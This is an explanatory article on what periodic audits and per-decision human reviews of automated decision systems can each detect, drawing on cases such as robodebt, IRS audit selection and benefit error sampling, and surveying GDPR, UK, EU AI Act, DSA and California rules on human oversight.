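# Periodic audit and per-decision review of automated systems: what each can and cannot catch

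## What periodic audits and per-decision reviews are

Periodic audit and per-decision review are the two main ways organisations check software that makes decisions about people. In a periodic audit, someone examines the system at intervals, using a sample of its decisions, summary statistics or records of how staff approved and ran it. In a per-decision review, a person examines one decision and can change it. Banks, insurers and welfare agencies use both, often on the same system. Both are commonly called "human oversight", so an organisation that does one can easily believe it has also done the other, even though the two methods produce different knowledge.

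Periodic audits and per-decision reviews are both ways of finding wrongful decisions, meaning decisions that the correct facts and the applicable rules do not support. Examples include refusing a benefit to someone who qualifies and paying a benefit at too high a rate. The mistake may affect only one case or recur in every case of its kind.

### The software and its wrapper

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers build one example, a bank's loan approval system. They run a learning algorithm on the transactions of past customers, including both those who repaid their loans and those who did not, to find patterns associated with repayment. The resulting model uses a new applicant's history to estimate the probability that the applicant will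 repay. The system then approves or refuses the loan based on that probability and anything else the bank considers relevant.

Automated decision-making does not require machine learning. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also applies the term to software running on predefined rules. A mistyped income limit in a simple rule can wrong as many people as a bad model can.

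The words "largely determines" cover software that formally only advises. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. When staff rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it operated on its own. That seems right, since an officer's approval changes little for the suspect if the software has in effect already determined the outcome.

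The governance wrapper consists of the audits, reviews, appeals and reporting duties that an organisation places around such a system without changing the system itself. Erpenbach (2026), on the Oxford law faculty's blog, lists what a company that uses AI usually has in place, including usage policies, approval workflows, model inventories and audit trails. For *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in use, including an insurer's claims software. That software denies a simple claim without human review if its confidence in the denial is high enough. A claims analyst decides the rest, and customers can appeal in either case.

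The analysts and the appeal route belong to the wrapper, and the insurer could replace the model inside it without changing either. Erpenbach warns that this lets a system keep its approval and documentation while its operation drifts away from what people originally reviewed.

### What auditors examine

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, runs a large periodic audit. For DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*, staff randomly selected around 12,900 claims, or 0.05% of all claims for the benefits they measured that year. They looked up the department's records on each claim, contacted the claimant and asked for evidence such as tenancy agreements and bank details. They then judged whether the award was correct and, if it wasn't, calculated the amount of the error and attributed it to fraud, a mistake by the claimant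 or a mistake by officials.

A periodic audit produces a set of rates. In *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), DWP estimated that it had overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of its benefit spending, through fraud and error. It also estimated that it had underpaid claimants by £1.2 billion, or 0.4% of spending, through official error. These figures cover the whole benefit system, including the work of both clerks and software.

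An aggregate audit produces a rate or a comparison between groups. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes one for food aid, which put the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, compared with a congressional threshold of 6% (USDA, 2026). Nobody could identify from that rate which families received the wrong amount of aid.

Many audits do not involve re-deciding cases. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, distinguishes governance, empirical and technical audits. Governance auditors check, mostly from paperwork, whether the organisation has the right policies and has followed them. Empirical auditors compare a system's inputs with its outputs. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending among people arrested in the US, by comparing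 its predictions with what happened over the following two years. Technical auditors inspect the system's data, code and method.

Readers of an annual report can't tell from the word "audited" which of these took place, and the difference matters because each can miss problems that another would catch. The DRCF uses the example of software that moderates hate speech. Governance auditors would read the platform's definition of hate speech, compare it with the law and check which posts go to a human moderator. They could report no problems in a month when the software took down thousands of harmless posts. Empirical auditors would set up dummy accounts, post harmful, harmless and ambiguous material and watch what the software did with it. They would have a fair chance of noticing the wrongful removals but generally couldn't explain them. To do that, somebody would have to examine the training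 data and the goals that the developers set for the model.

Auditors also depend on the data the organisation gives them. Outsiders may get only summary statistics, or individual records that the organisation has stripped down or anonymised. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two systems, one predicting reoffending and the other predicting healthcare coverage. The audits measured whether each system treated groups equally, which is one of the simplest tasks in the field. Even for this task, stripping down or anonymising the individual records could raise error rates so much that the assessments became unreliable. Individual records are therefore not always more useful to an auditor than accurate summary statistics.

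Auditors describe the system as it was when they examined it. The DRCF points out that developers retrain some models weekly or even daily, and performance figures from before a retraining may no longer hold after it.

### When reviewers step in

Reviews differ mainly in when they happen. At a lender in Jorgensen and colleagues' collection, credit officers accept or reject the software's recommendation before a decision takes effect. The number of officers who must review an application depends on factors such as the size of the loan.

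A review can also come after a decision, usually because the person affected appeals. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, class appeals as a remedy, and they see the main limit on such remedies as whether anyone can still reverse the action or compensate for it. A bank can recover a fraudulent payment if it spots the fraud in time, but it is much harder to restore the situation of a tenant who lost her home while waiting for a housing benefit appeal.

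In live supervision, which engineers call having a "human on the loop", a person watches the system at work and can intervene. Manheim and Homewood argue that this works only if the supervisor understands the system and its outputs and can act before the harm occurs. They give a car's fuel injection as an example of a system that runs too fast for this. Live supervision is review only in a loose sense, because the supervisor watches a stream of decisions and gives only a few of them a per-decision review.

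A person's presence before the decision also does not guarantee a review. Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements in which a person's job is to approve the computer's output, within a process that was not designed to accommodate their judgement. Such approval is a formality, whereas a review requires someone to examine the decision and make changes that take effect.

Writers divide the oversight of automated systems in different ways, which causes confusion. The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, which it considers the most consequential stage because the operator can still act before the output takes effect. Manheim and Homewood call operational measures before or during a system's use "control", and call what happens afterwards or at the level of policy "oversight". Their scheme is sensible for people who design systems, but it groups an appeal with an annual audit, and the two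 are very different to someone who has just lost a benefit.

### How the system performs, and whether this decision is right

An audit evaluates how the system performs, while a review checks whether a particular decision is right. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of software that finds abusive content online, makes the same distinction. It describes detection and review as producing the individual judgements, and auditing as a system-level evaluation of whether those judgements are fair and stable over time.

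Knowing how often a system is right leaves open whether a particular decision was right, and vice versa. Suppose auditors establish beyond doubt that a system is right 99 times in 100. A claimant who was refused still does not know whether hers is the hundredth case. If she appeals and wins, the agency learns that one decision was wrong but almost nothing about the error rate, because even a good system eventually makes a wrong decision.

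The DWP does both kinds of work and keeps them separate. Its *Background information and methodology note* distinguishes the estimates, which rest on a representative sample, from the department's fraud investigations. The department also runs Targeted Case Review, a programme whose staff check existing claims to find and correct fraud and error. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the National Audit Office, which audits UK public spending, reports that around 6,000 people were doing this work by March 2025 and had reviewed 1.15 million claims. That is about ninety claims for every one in the 2025 sample. The sample is big enough to estimate a national rate but far too small to correct awards across the benefit system. The case reviews do correct awards, but if the department picks claims it has reason to suspect, as the programme's name suggests, the error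 rate among them is a poor guide to the rate among other claims.

Some checks have features of both audits and reviews. The DWP's auditors examine their sampled claims one at a time, so each of those claimants gets something close to a review. It is still an audit, because the department chose the claimants at random to estimate the rate. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) also combines the two, with a method that scores each hiring decision for bias so that human reviewers can begin with the applicants whom the software most probably harmed.

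Auditors can also examine the reviewers. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, Spanish software for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate describes the reviews as a whole and does not show whether an officer was right to agree in a particular case.

### A benefits agency

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses software to decide 20,000 claims a month, each from a different person. Normally 1% of the decisions are wrong, which affects 200 people a month. Then a faulty update raises the error rate to 3%, which affects 600 people, so the fault adds 400 wrongful decisions each month it lasts.

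When the agency audits the system, its auditors draw 300 claims at random from the current month and decide each one from scratch. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume they always reach the right answer.

A sample of 300 claims out of 20,000 covers 1.5% of them, so in a normal month it will include, on average, 3 of the 200 wronged people. Some samples will include five or six, and about one in twenty will include none. Even if the agency corrects every error its auditors find, an average of 197 people are left with a wrong decision, and the next audit will not reach them because it draws on a later month's claims. The EDPS raises the same concern about sampling in general, that people outside the sample may live with errors nobody notices.

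The audit still measured the error rate correctly, as the auditors intended. It found three errors in 300 claims, or 1%, which is the true rate. The sample is also large by real standards. At the DWP's sampling rate of 0.05%, the agency would re-decide 10 claims instead of 300, and its auditors would find a wronged claimant in about one of every ten audits.

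## Which errors show in one case and which only across many

The benefits agency's auditors would find more of the people wronged each month if they used a larger sample. But they would miss some faults even if they read all 20,000 files one at a time, because no single file contains any sign of them. Other faults would be obvious to anyone who opened the right file, but they barely change the error rate.

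### Sorting faults by where they leave a trace

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for planning human oversight, uses the example of software that evaluates job interviews. The software may misjudge applicants when the audio is poor or discriminate against people whose first language isn't English. The framework therefore lists separate tasks for overseers, who must check individual evaluations, group-level performance and any sign of discrimination. Someone who listens to one bad recording can tell that its score is unreliable, but she would need many scores to notice that non-native speakers tend to get lower ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) similarly treats inaccurate and unfair outputs as different things to detect.

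An organisation can sort any fault it worries about by working through four questions:

1. Does the affected person have a decision on file? If she gave up halfway through the application form, reviewers and auditors of decisions have nothing to examine.
2. Could a competent person show that the decision was wrong using only that file, the evidence the claimant can supply and the law? If so, a review can catch the fault.
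3. If not, what would she have to compare the file with? It could be decisions about another group, last year's decisions, a nearly identical case or earlier decisions about the same person. An audit can catch the fault only if the auditors make that particular comparison.
4. Where do the reviewers and auditors get their idea of the right answer? If they take it from the same rule, data or score that produced the decision, they will probably repeat the mistake.

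People who plan oversight tend to skip the last question, and it can overturn the answers to the others.

### Errors in the facts of a case

Suppose the agency's software makes a one-off error, misreading a payslip and recording a monthly income of £1,700 instead of £1,200. A reviewer who has the payslip will spot the error, but one who has only the extracted figure probably won't, because £1,700 is a plausible income. Larger mistakes are easier to spot. Caetano and colleagues point out that a bank manager would question an applicant about an unreasonably high or low income before deciding on the loan, whereas software does so only if somebody has programmed the check. Auditors will find the misread payslip if the claim is in their sample. Otherwise it is one wrong decision among 20,000 and changes the error rate by 0.005 percentage points.

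A case file can be accurate but lack an important fact. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare claimant whose hardship nobody has documented. It wants software to pass such cases to a person, but warns that systems often fail to recognise when a case is unusual, so the claimant who most needs a reviewer may never get one. A reviewer also has to do more than read the file. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that he is caring for his siblings. A teacher who saw only his marks would have no reason to disagree with the grade. Auditors who only compare a system's inputs with its outputs cannot discover a missing circumstance either, but the DWP's staff can, because they contact the claimants in their sample.

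When software doesn't account for a circumstance, it can make the same error about many people. NarxCare, used in the US, flags patients who may be hiding an opioid addiction by getting drugs from several doctors. Caetano and colleagues cite a press report of a study in which cancer patients, who often see several specialists, accounted for 20% of the erroneous flags. A doctor who knows her patient has cancer can disregard the flag, but somebody has to count flags across many patients to discover that the software repeatedly makes this error.

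Systematic errors are those a system repeats in every case of a certain kind. For these errors, the main difference between review and audit is that an audit is more likely to reveal the repetition. If someone mistypes an income limit, a reviewer who knows the correct limit can find the mistake in the first affected file she opens, but she may take it for a one-off and correct only that award. Auditors who find the same mistake in six of 300 claims will suspect a common cause, and they can estimate how many people it has affected.

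### Two systems with the same error rate

Suppose the same 20,000 people claim from the agency every month and the software decides each claim afresh. Two versions of the software each make errors that harm 200 people a month. One makes its errors at random, while the other harms the same 200 people every month, perhaps because it cannot handle their type of employment contract.

Both versions make 2,400 wrong decisions a year, an error rate of 1%. Under the random version, a claimant has an 89% chance (0.99¹²) of getting through the year without an error. About 2,270 people are wronged at least once, nearly all of them only once, and about four are wronged three times or more. Under the other version, 200 people receive twelve wrong decisions in a row and the remaining 19,800 receive none. If an error means losing the month's payment, those 200 people lose a full year of payments, while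 most people wronged under the random version lose one month's payment.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure this difference. It examines people who fail everywhere they apply, such as job applicants whom every employer rejects because the employers use similar screening software. The measure divides the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. We can apply it to the agency by treating two months as two decision-makers. Unrelated errors would affect 1% of 1% of claimants, or two people, in both months. The random version wrongs about two people twice, for a ratio of about 1, while the other version wrongs 200 people twice, for a ratio of 100.

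In tests on three datasets, Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, which suggests that auditors who only compare groups would underestimate it. Sharing a large general-purpose model had mixed effects.

The agency's auditors can tell the two versions apart without a larger sample. They find three wronged people in an average month, and they can have the system decide those people's claims again the following month. The version that errs at random will get all three right 97% of the time, while the version that repeats its errors will get all three wrong. A reviewer with one claimant's full history could also notice the repetition. The monthly error rate would not help the auditors or the reviewer distinguish the versions.

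### Refusals that are each defensible

A fault can also show in the statistics without showing in any single file. Suppose officers have discretion to refuse a hardship payment when the evidence is thin. They decide 500 applications from each of two groups, and refuse 150 in one group (30%) and 100 in the other (20%). A reviewer reads all 250 refusals and finds each defensible.

To judge whether the gap could be luck, we compare it with its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. Across all 1,000 files the refusal rate is 25%, so the standard error is

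√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

The actual gap of 10 points is about 3.7 standard errors. If the officers treated the groups alike, a gap that large would occur about once in 4,000 such comparisons. With only ten files from each group, the expected result would be three refusals against two, which nobody would remark on. Audits of any small group have the same problem.

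Suppose an audit finds that officers refused 150 of 500 applicants (30%) in one group and 20% in another. This gap doesn't prove discrimination. Applicants in the first group may more often leave out a document, in which case the auditors should compare only complete applications. If the gap remains, they still can't tell whom the officers wronged. At a 20% refusal rate, the first group would have had 100 refusals, but the auditors can't identify the extra 50. The officers may even have treated the first group correctly and been too lenient with the second.

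When software makes the decision, auditors can sometimes identify the individual people behind a gap in outcomes between groups. The method in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* changes an applicant's protected traits, such as race, and known stand-ins for those traits to the values of the advantaged group, and scores the application again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the traits or their stand-ins made the difference. The method misses the influence of any stand-in the auditor hasn't listed. Human officers are harder to test this way because they may remember the file.

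### How the IRS chose whom to audit

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) found a gap of this kind at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The IRS decided whether to open a tax audit of each person's return, and the researchers carried out an aggregate audit of those decisions. Being selected matters to people on low incomes because the IRS typically freezes their refund until the tax audit ends.

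Elzayn and colleagues had data on about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for ordinary tax audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the gap in tax audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. First, they weighted each taxpayer by that probability, so that someone with a probability of 0.8 counted as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one. Second, they fitted a straight line relating tax audits to the probability and took its slope as the gap. Using North Carolina voter records, in which people state their own race, they found evidence that weighting underestimates the gap and the straight line overestimates it, so the true figure should lie between the two.

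By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The upper estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. By these estimates, Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely as other taxpayers to be audited. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes.

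This could happen without any IRS employee knowing or considering anyone's race. A program that used no information about race picked about three-quarters of the audited returns that claimed the credit, and no one reviewed its selections. Differences in underreporting don't explain the gap either, because Black claimants faced more audits than others at every level of underreporting.

To find the cause, the researchers turned to nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had audited at random. These show what was wrong with a return regardless of whether the software would have picked it. The researchers used the ones that claimed the credit to simulate different selection rules, keeping the number of tax audits the same:

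| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of tax credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of tax credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest actual underreporting of tax of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

A program that looks for overclaimed credits mostly finds mistakes about which children a person may claim, and these were more common among Black claimants. The people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the racial gap in audit rates came in large part from the decision to look for overclaimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. This conclusion rests on simulation because the IRS's selection program is confidential, but the simulated results for predicted overclaims are very close to what the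 IRS did.

A reviewer who opened one selected return would have found a claim that resembled other overclaims, which is a good reason to check it. The problem was the choice of what to look for, and its effect on Black taxpayers appeared only when someone compared millions of returns. Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, told Congress that the agency's internal work had confirmed the study's general findings.

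The IRS also has to analyze many cases together to find out whether its changes to the selection process have worked. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report from the inspector general who oversees the agency, the IRS planned to estimate the racial makeup of the people it had selected after the new tax audits finished. It had not yet set measurable goals for reducing the racial gap.

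### When the reviewer repeats the machine's mistake

A reviewer can correct a systematic error only if she has a way to reach a different answer from the machine. In 2015 the Australian government introduced the system now known as robodebt, which compared tax and welfare records to find people who had been overpaid welfare. As Caetano and colleagues explain, it treated the income on a person's tax record as spread evenly over the year, although officials knew this was often wrong.

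A hypothetical student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits, with no earnings, for the other half. Her tax record shows A$13,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 each, so she seems to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. A reviewer who checks the case by averaging her income will also get A$500 and wrongly confirm a debt. A reviewer who asks for her payslips instead will find that she owes nothing.

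Adding reviewers doesn't help catch errors caused by the averaging rule if they all use that rule. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of the ordinary mistakes in the cases she checks. If a second reviewer with the same success rate checks the same cases, and her lapses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, together they miss only 20% of 20%, or 4%. But neither corrects any of the wrongful debts that result from averaging, and a third reviewer using the same rule wouldn't either, however careful they all are.

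Reviewers can also adopt a system's mistakes after seeing its output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without a software-generated risk score. The score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions, because people anchored on the number. Such shared errors also caused harm in Michigan, where unemployment agency staff upheld false fraud findings produced by the agency's software.

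Auditors can have the same problem. Caetano and colleagues describe health software that used predictions of patients' future costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had poorer access to care, so they were sicker than white patients with the same costs. Auditors who compared the predicted costs with the actual ones might well have passed the software, because they would have been using the same measure as the developers. Researchers exposed the fault by measuring patients' health directly.

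The software in Australia's Robodebt scheme correctly applied an unlawful rule. The law required the welfare agency to satisfy itself that a debt existed, which it could not do by matching records. Auditors who tested whether the software followed its specification would have found no errors. In principle, a reviewer or auditor could have found the problem in a single file, but only if they compared the rule with the law and were allowed to question it. Reviewers who are told to apply the manual do not have that permission.

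### Like cases, drift and missing people

Inconsistent treatment is hard to detect by either method. Suppose two officers each decide the same 100 applications and each refuse 25, but only 10 of their refusals are the same. They disagree about 30 applicants, whose outcome depends on which officer gets the file. Their refusal rates are identical, and each decision may look reasonable to a reviewer if the rules leave room for discretion. Auditors can find the inconsistency by giving both officers the same files or by comparing their decisions on very similar cases. Software with fixed rules is more consistent because the same inputs always produce the same output, but it may still treat two people differently because of a trivial difference in their records.

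Drift, a gradual change in how well a system performs, shows only when results are compared with earlier ones. Someone reviewing a single decision sees what looks like an ordinary mistake. Because performance may decline more for some groups than for others, Caetano and colleagues recommend tracking particular groups as well as overall performance.

People who never apply, or who give up before a decision is made, are the hardest to find. Elzayn and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that tax audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for. An audit of the next year's claims would miss anyone who was discouraged from filing one. To find these people, auditors would need other information, such as a list of unfinished applications or an estimate of how many people qualify.

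In a related group of cases, the decision on file was not made on the merits. When a taxpayer doesn't answer the IRS's letters, the agency generally disallows what she claimed. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS records these cases as tax audits that led to a change, just as it records those in which it confirmed a mistake. The IRS uses past results to plan future tax audits, so it could select the kinds of returns whose filers tend not to reply. Reviewers could catch this problem by checking whether anyone had examined the evidence, and auditors by counting the unanswered cases separately.

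The table sets out what each method can detect. It assumes that reviewers and auditors don't share the machine's mistake.

| Type of error | Per-decision review | Periodic audit |
|---|---|---|
| One-off factual error | Yes, with the original document | Only if the case is in the sample |
| Circumstances missing from the data | Yes, if the reviewer hears from the person | Only if auditors contact the people in the sample |
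| Systematic error | Yes, but the reviewer may take it for a one-off | Yes, including roughly how many people it affects |
| Errors that keep hitting the same people | Yes, with the person's full history | Only if auditors link decisions about the same person |
| Unequal treatment of groups | No, if each decision is defensible | Yes, with enough cases and data on group membership |
| Drift over time | No | Yes, if auditors repeat the same measurement |
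| Inconsistent treatment of like cases | No | Only if auditors compare matched or repeated cases |
| Unlawful rule applied correctly | Only if the reviewer checks the rule against the law | Only if auditors check the rule against the law |
| People who never reach a decision | No | No, unless auditors look beyond the decision records |

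## Deciding which decisions a person must review

Reviews and audits catch different errors, so most organisations need both. An audit can work from a few hundred cases, but a review takes a person's time for every decision examined, so someone has to choose which decisions to review. Legislators have already made part of that choice, though their rules differ between jurisdictions.

### What the law already requires

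Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. A proposed legislative package would amend the GDPR, but the EU's institutions were still negotiating it in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

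A decision falls outside Article 22 once a person takes a real part in it, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. European data protection authorities anticipated this, and their guidance requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a reviewer needs authority, competence, independence, time and information. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

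The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply to earlier decisions. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), called this a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy.

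In the UK, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rested on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations that settle the question for particular kinds of case. According to a note on recruitment from Chambers and Partners, the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The safeguards, including the right to demand a real review, cover only solely automated decisions, so a person loses them if her employer passes off a token approval as meaningful.

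The EU's AI Act mostly regulates systems rather than individual decisions. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess eligibility for benefits, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the outputs, notice anomalies, override a result and stop the system, but they need not examine every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although legislators may relax this rule for police and border authorities. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime.

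In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed part of the Act. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those for recruitment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

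Article 72 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. It probably has little effect so far, because developers must monitor compliance with requirements that do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then either.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) combines individual complaints with audits. Article 20, which has applied generally since February 2024, lets users of online platforms complain about moderation decisions, such as removing a post or leaving up one they reported. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, not by software alone. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditors check whether the company is meeting its duties under the Act and do not rule on individual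 complaints.

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies to employers from 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. The law does not require audits, unlike New York City's hiring law, which requires a yearly bias audit.

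Corroboration is a weaker test than it sounds because the reviewer may use the data that produced the output, as well as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews. A manager who rereads the same faulty delivery records as the software would arguably satisfy the text but repeat the mistake, just as a robodebt reviewer would by averaging a student's income a second time.

| Law | Applies from | Individual review | System-level checks |
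|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Yes, for significant decisions, but often only on request where an exception allows full automation | None in this article |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | On request, after a solely automated significant decision | None in these articles |
| AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Only for remote biometric identification | Yes, developers must make oversight possible |
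| AI Act, Article 72 | 2 August 2026 | No | Yes, monitoring by the developer |
| DSA, Article 20 | February 2024 | On complaint, though lawyers disagree about how much a person must do | None in this article |
| DSA, Article 37 | August 2023 for the first platforms | No | Yes, a yearly independent audit |
| California, SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Yes, when an employer relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss | None |

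### The case for overseeing the system instead

Laws that require a reviewer are based on the assumption that the reviewer will improve the decision. Green examined 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasized the official's discretion and seven called for meaningful human involvement. He concluded that little evidence supports any of these approaches, because most studies find that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong.

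Green also argues that the promise of human review helps agencies adopt tools they could not otherwise defend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, might be inaccurate or biased, but it let judges consider the scores in sentencing provided they kept their discretion. Green argues that if the court didn't trust the tool without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for trusting the tool with that oversight. If an agency expects its staff to override a tool often, he thinks it should improve the tool or stop using it.

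Review can also shift the blame onto junior staff. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, yet he blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the software also blamed its users. The detectives should have investigated properly, but they weren't the ones who decided that the department would use such a system.

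Green would put the main check before adoption. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It would publish the justification, and the public would have to review and approve it before the agency could use the algorithm. Under this process, the officials behind Australia's robodebt scheme would have had to explain publicly how a yearly income could prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A determined government might have pushed the scheme through anyway, but critics could have challenged this method before it produced any debts.

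Regulators tend to treat social media moderation as a series of small court cases and give users more rights to appeal. Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that this produces "accountability theatre", because the most important decisions are made before any individual case arises and appeals don't change them.

Suppose a platform lowers the score threshold at which its software removes a post, and the software starts taking down 50,000 harmless posts a day. If users appeal 1% of the removals and win every time, the platform restores 500 posts. The other 49,500 stay down, and the same thing happens the next day. A regulator who reads the 500 successful appeals might conclude that the appeals process works perfectly. Somebody has to question the new threshold to protect the other users.

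### What a good average leaves out

Suppose the benefits agency has done everything Green asks. It has justified its software, the public has approved it, and only 1% of its decisions are wrong. Despite the approval and the low error rate, 200 people a month still get a wrong decision, including a woman who doesn't receive the money she is owed because the software misread her payslip.

A person who disputes an agency's decision needs its reasons, because otherwise she may never find out that it recorded the wrong income. She also needs a hearing, even if that only means that someone with power over the decision looks at her payslip, and a remedy if she is right. An audit would give her these only if her case happened to be in the sample, and perhaps not even then. If the agency answers her complaint by quoting its error rate, it is asking her to accept a loss because it treated other people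 correctly, which would be a bad answer even if she were the only person it had wronged.

Green accepts part of this argument. He doesn't want governments simply to abandon human oversight, and he cites the philosophical view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical or contextual questions. His evidence is also less relevant to the misread payslip. Much of it concerns people reviewing predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, often with no better information than the algorithm had. A reviewer who has the payslip has better information and doesn't need to predict anything.

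But a right to review on request does little for people who don't use it. Green points out that it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, who may not know about the right or have the means to use it. If 20 of the 200 wronged claimants appeal, even a perfect appeals process does nothing for the other 180.

Klonick (2023) replies to Douek in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*. Much of the reply disputes Douek's account of earlier scholarship, which matters little for the design of oversight. But Klonick also argues that individual decisions are essential parts of the system, so nobody can understand the system while ignoring them. Klonick warns that presenting the two approaches as alternatives could undo user protections that advocates fought hard to win.

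Klonick is right that a regulator can pursue both individual appeals and broader reform. Douek's stated aim, which Klonick quotes, is to expand reform beyond correcting individual errors, and that doesn't require abolishing appeals. But Klonick doesn't answer Douek's point about priorities. A regulator with a small staff has to choose, and it may protect more users by investigating a removal threshold than by adding another stage of appeal.

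### Using complaints to repair the system

In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Griffin and Stallman take an intermediate position, arguing that people should review complaints mainly to improve the automated system. They propose a small, well-trained and well-paid team that studies a representative sample of decisions and feeds its corrections back into the system. If the software confuses news reports about terrorism with terrorist recruitment, for example, the reviewers would identify the features that distinguish them. They prefer this to a large, overworked staff who glance at every complaint and usually agree with the software.

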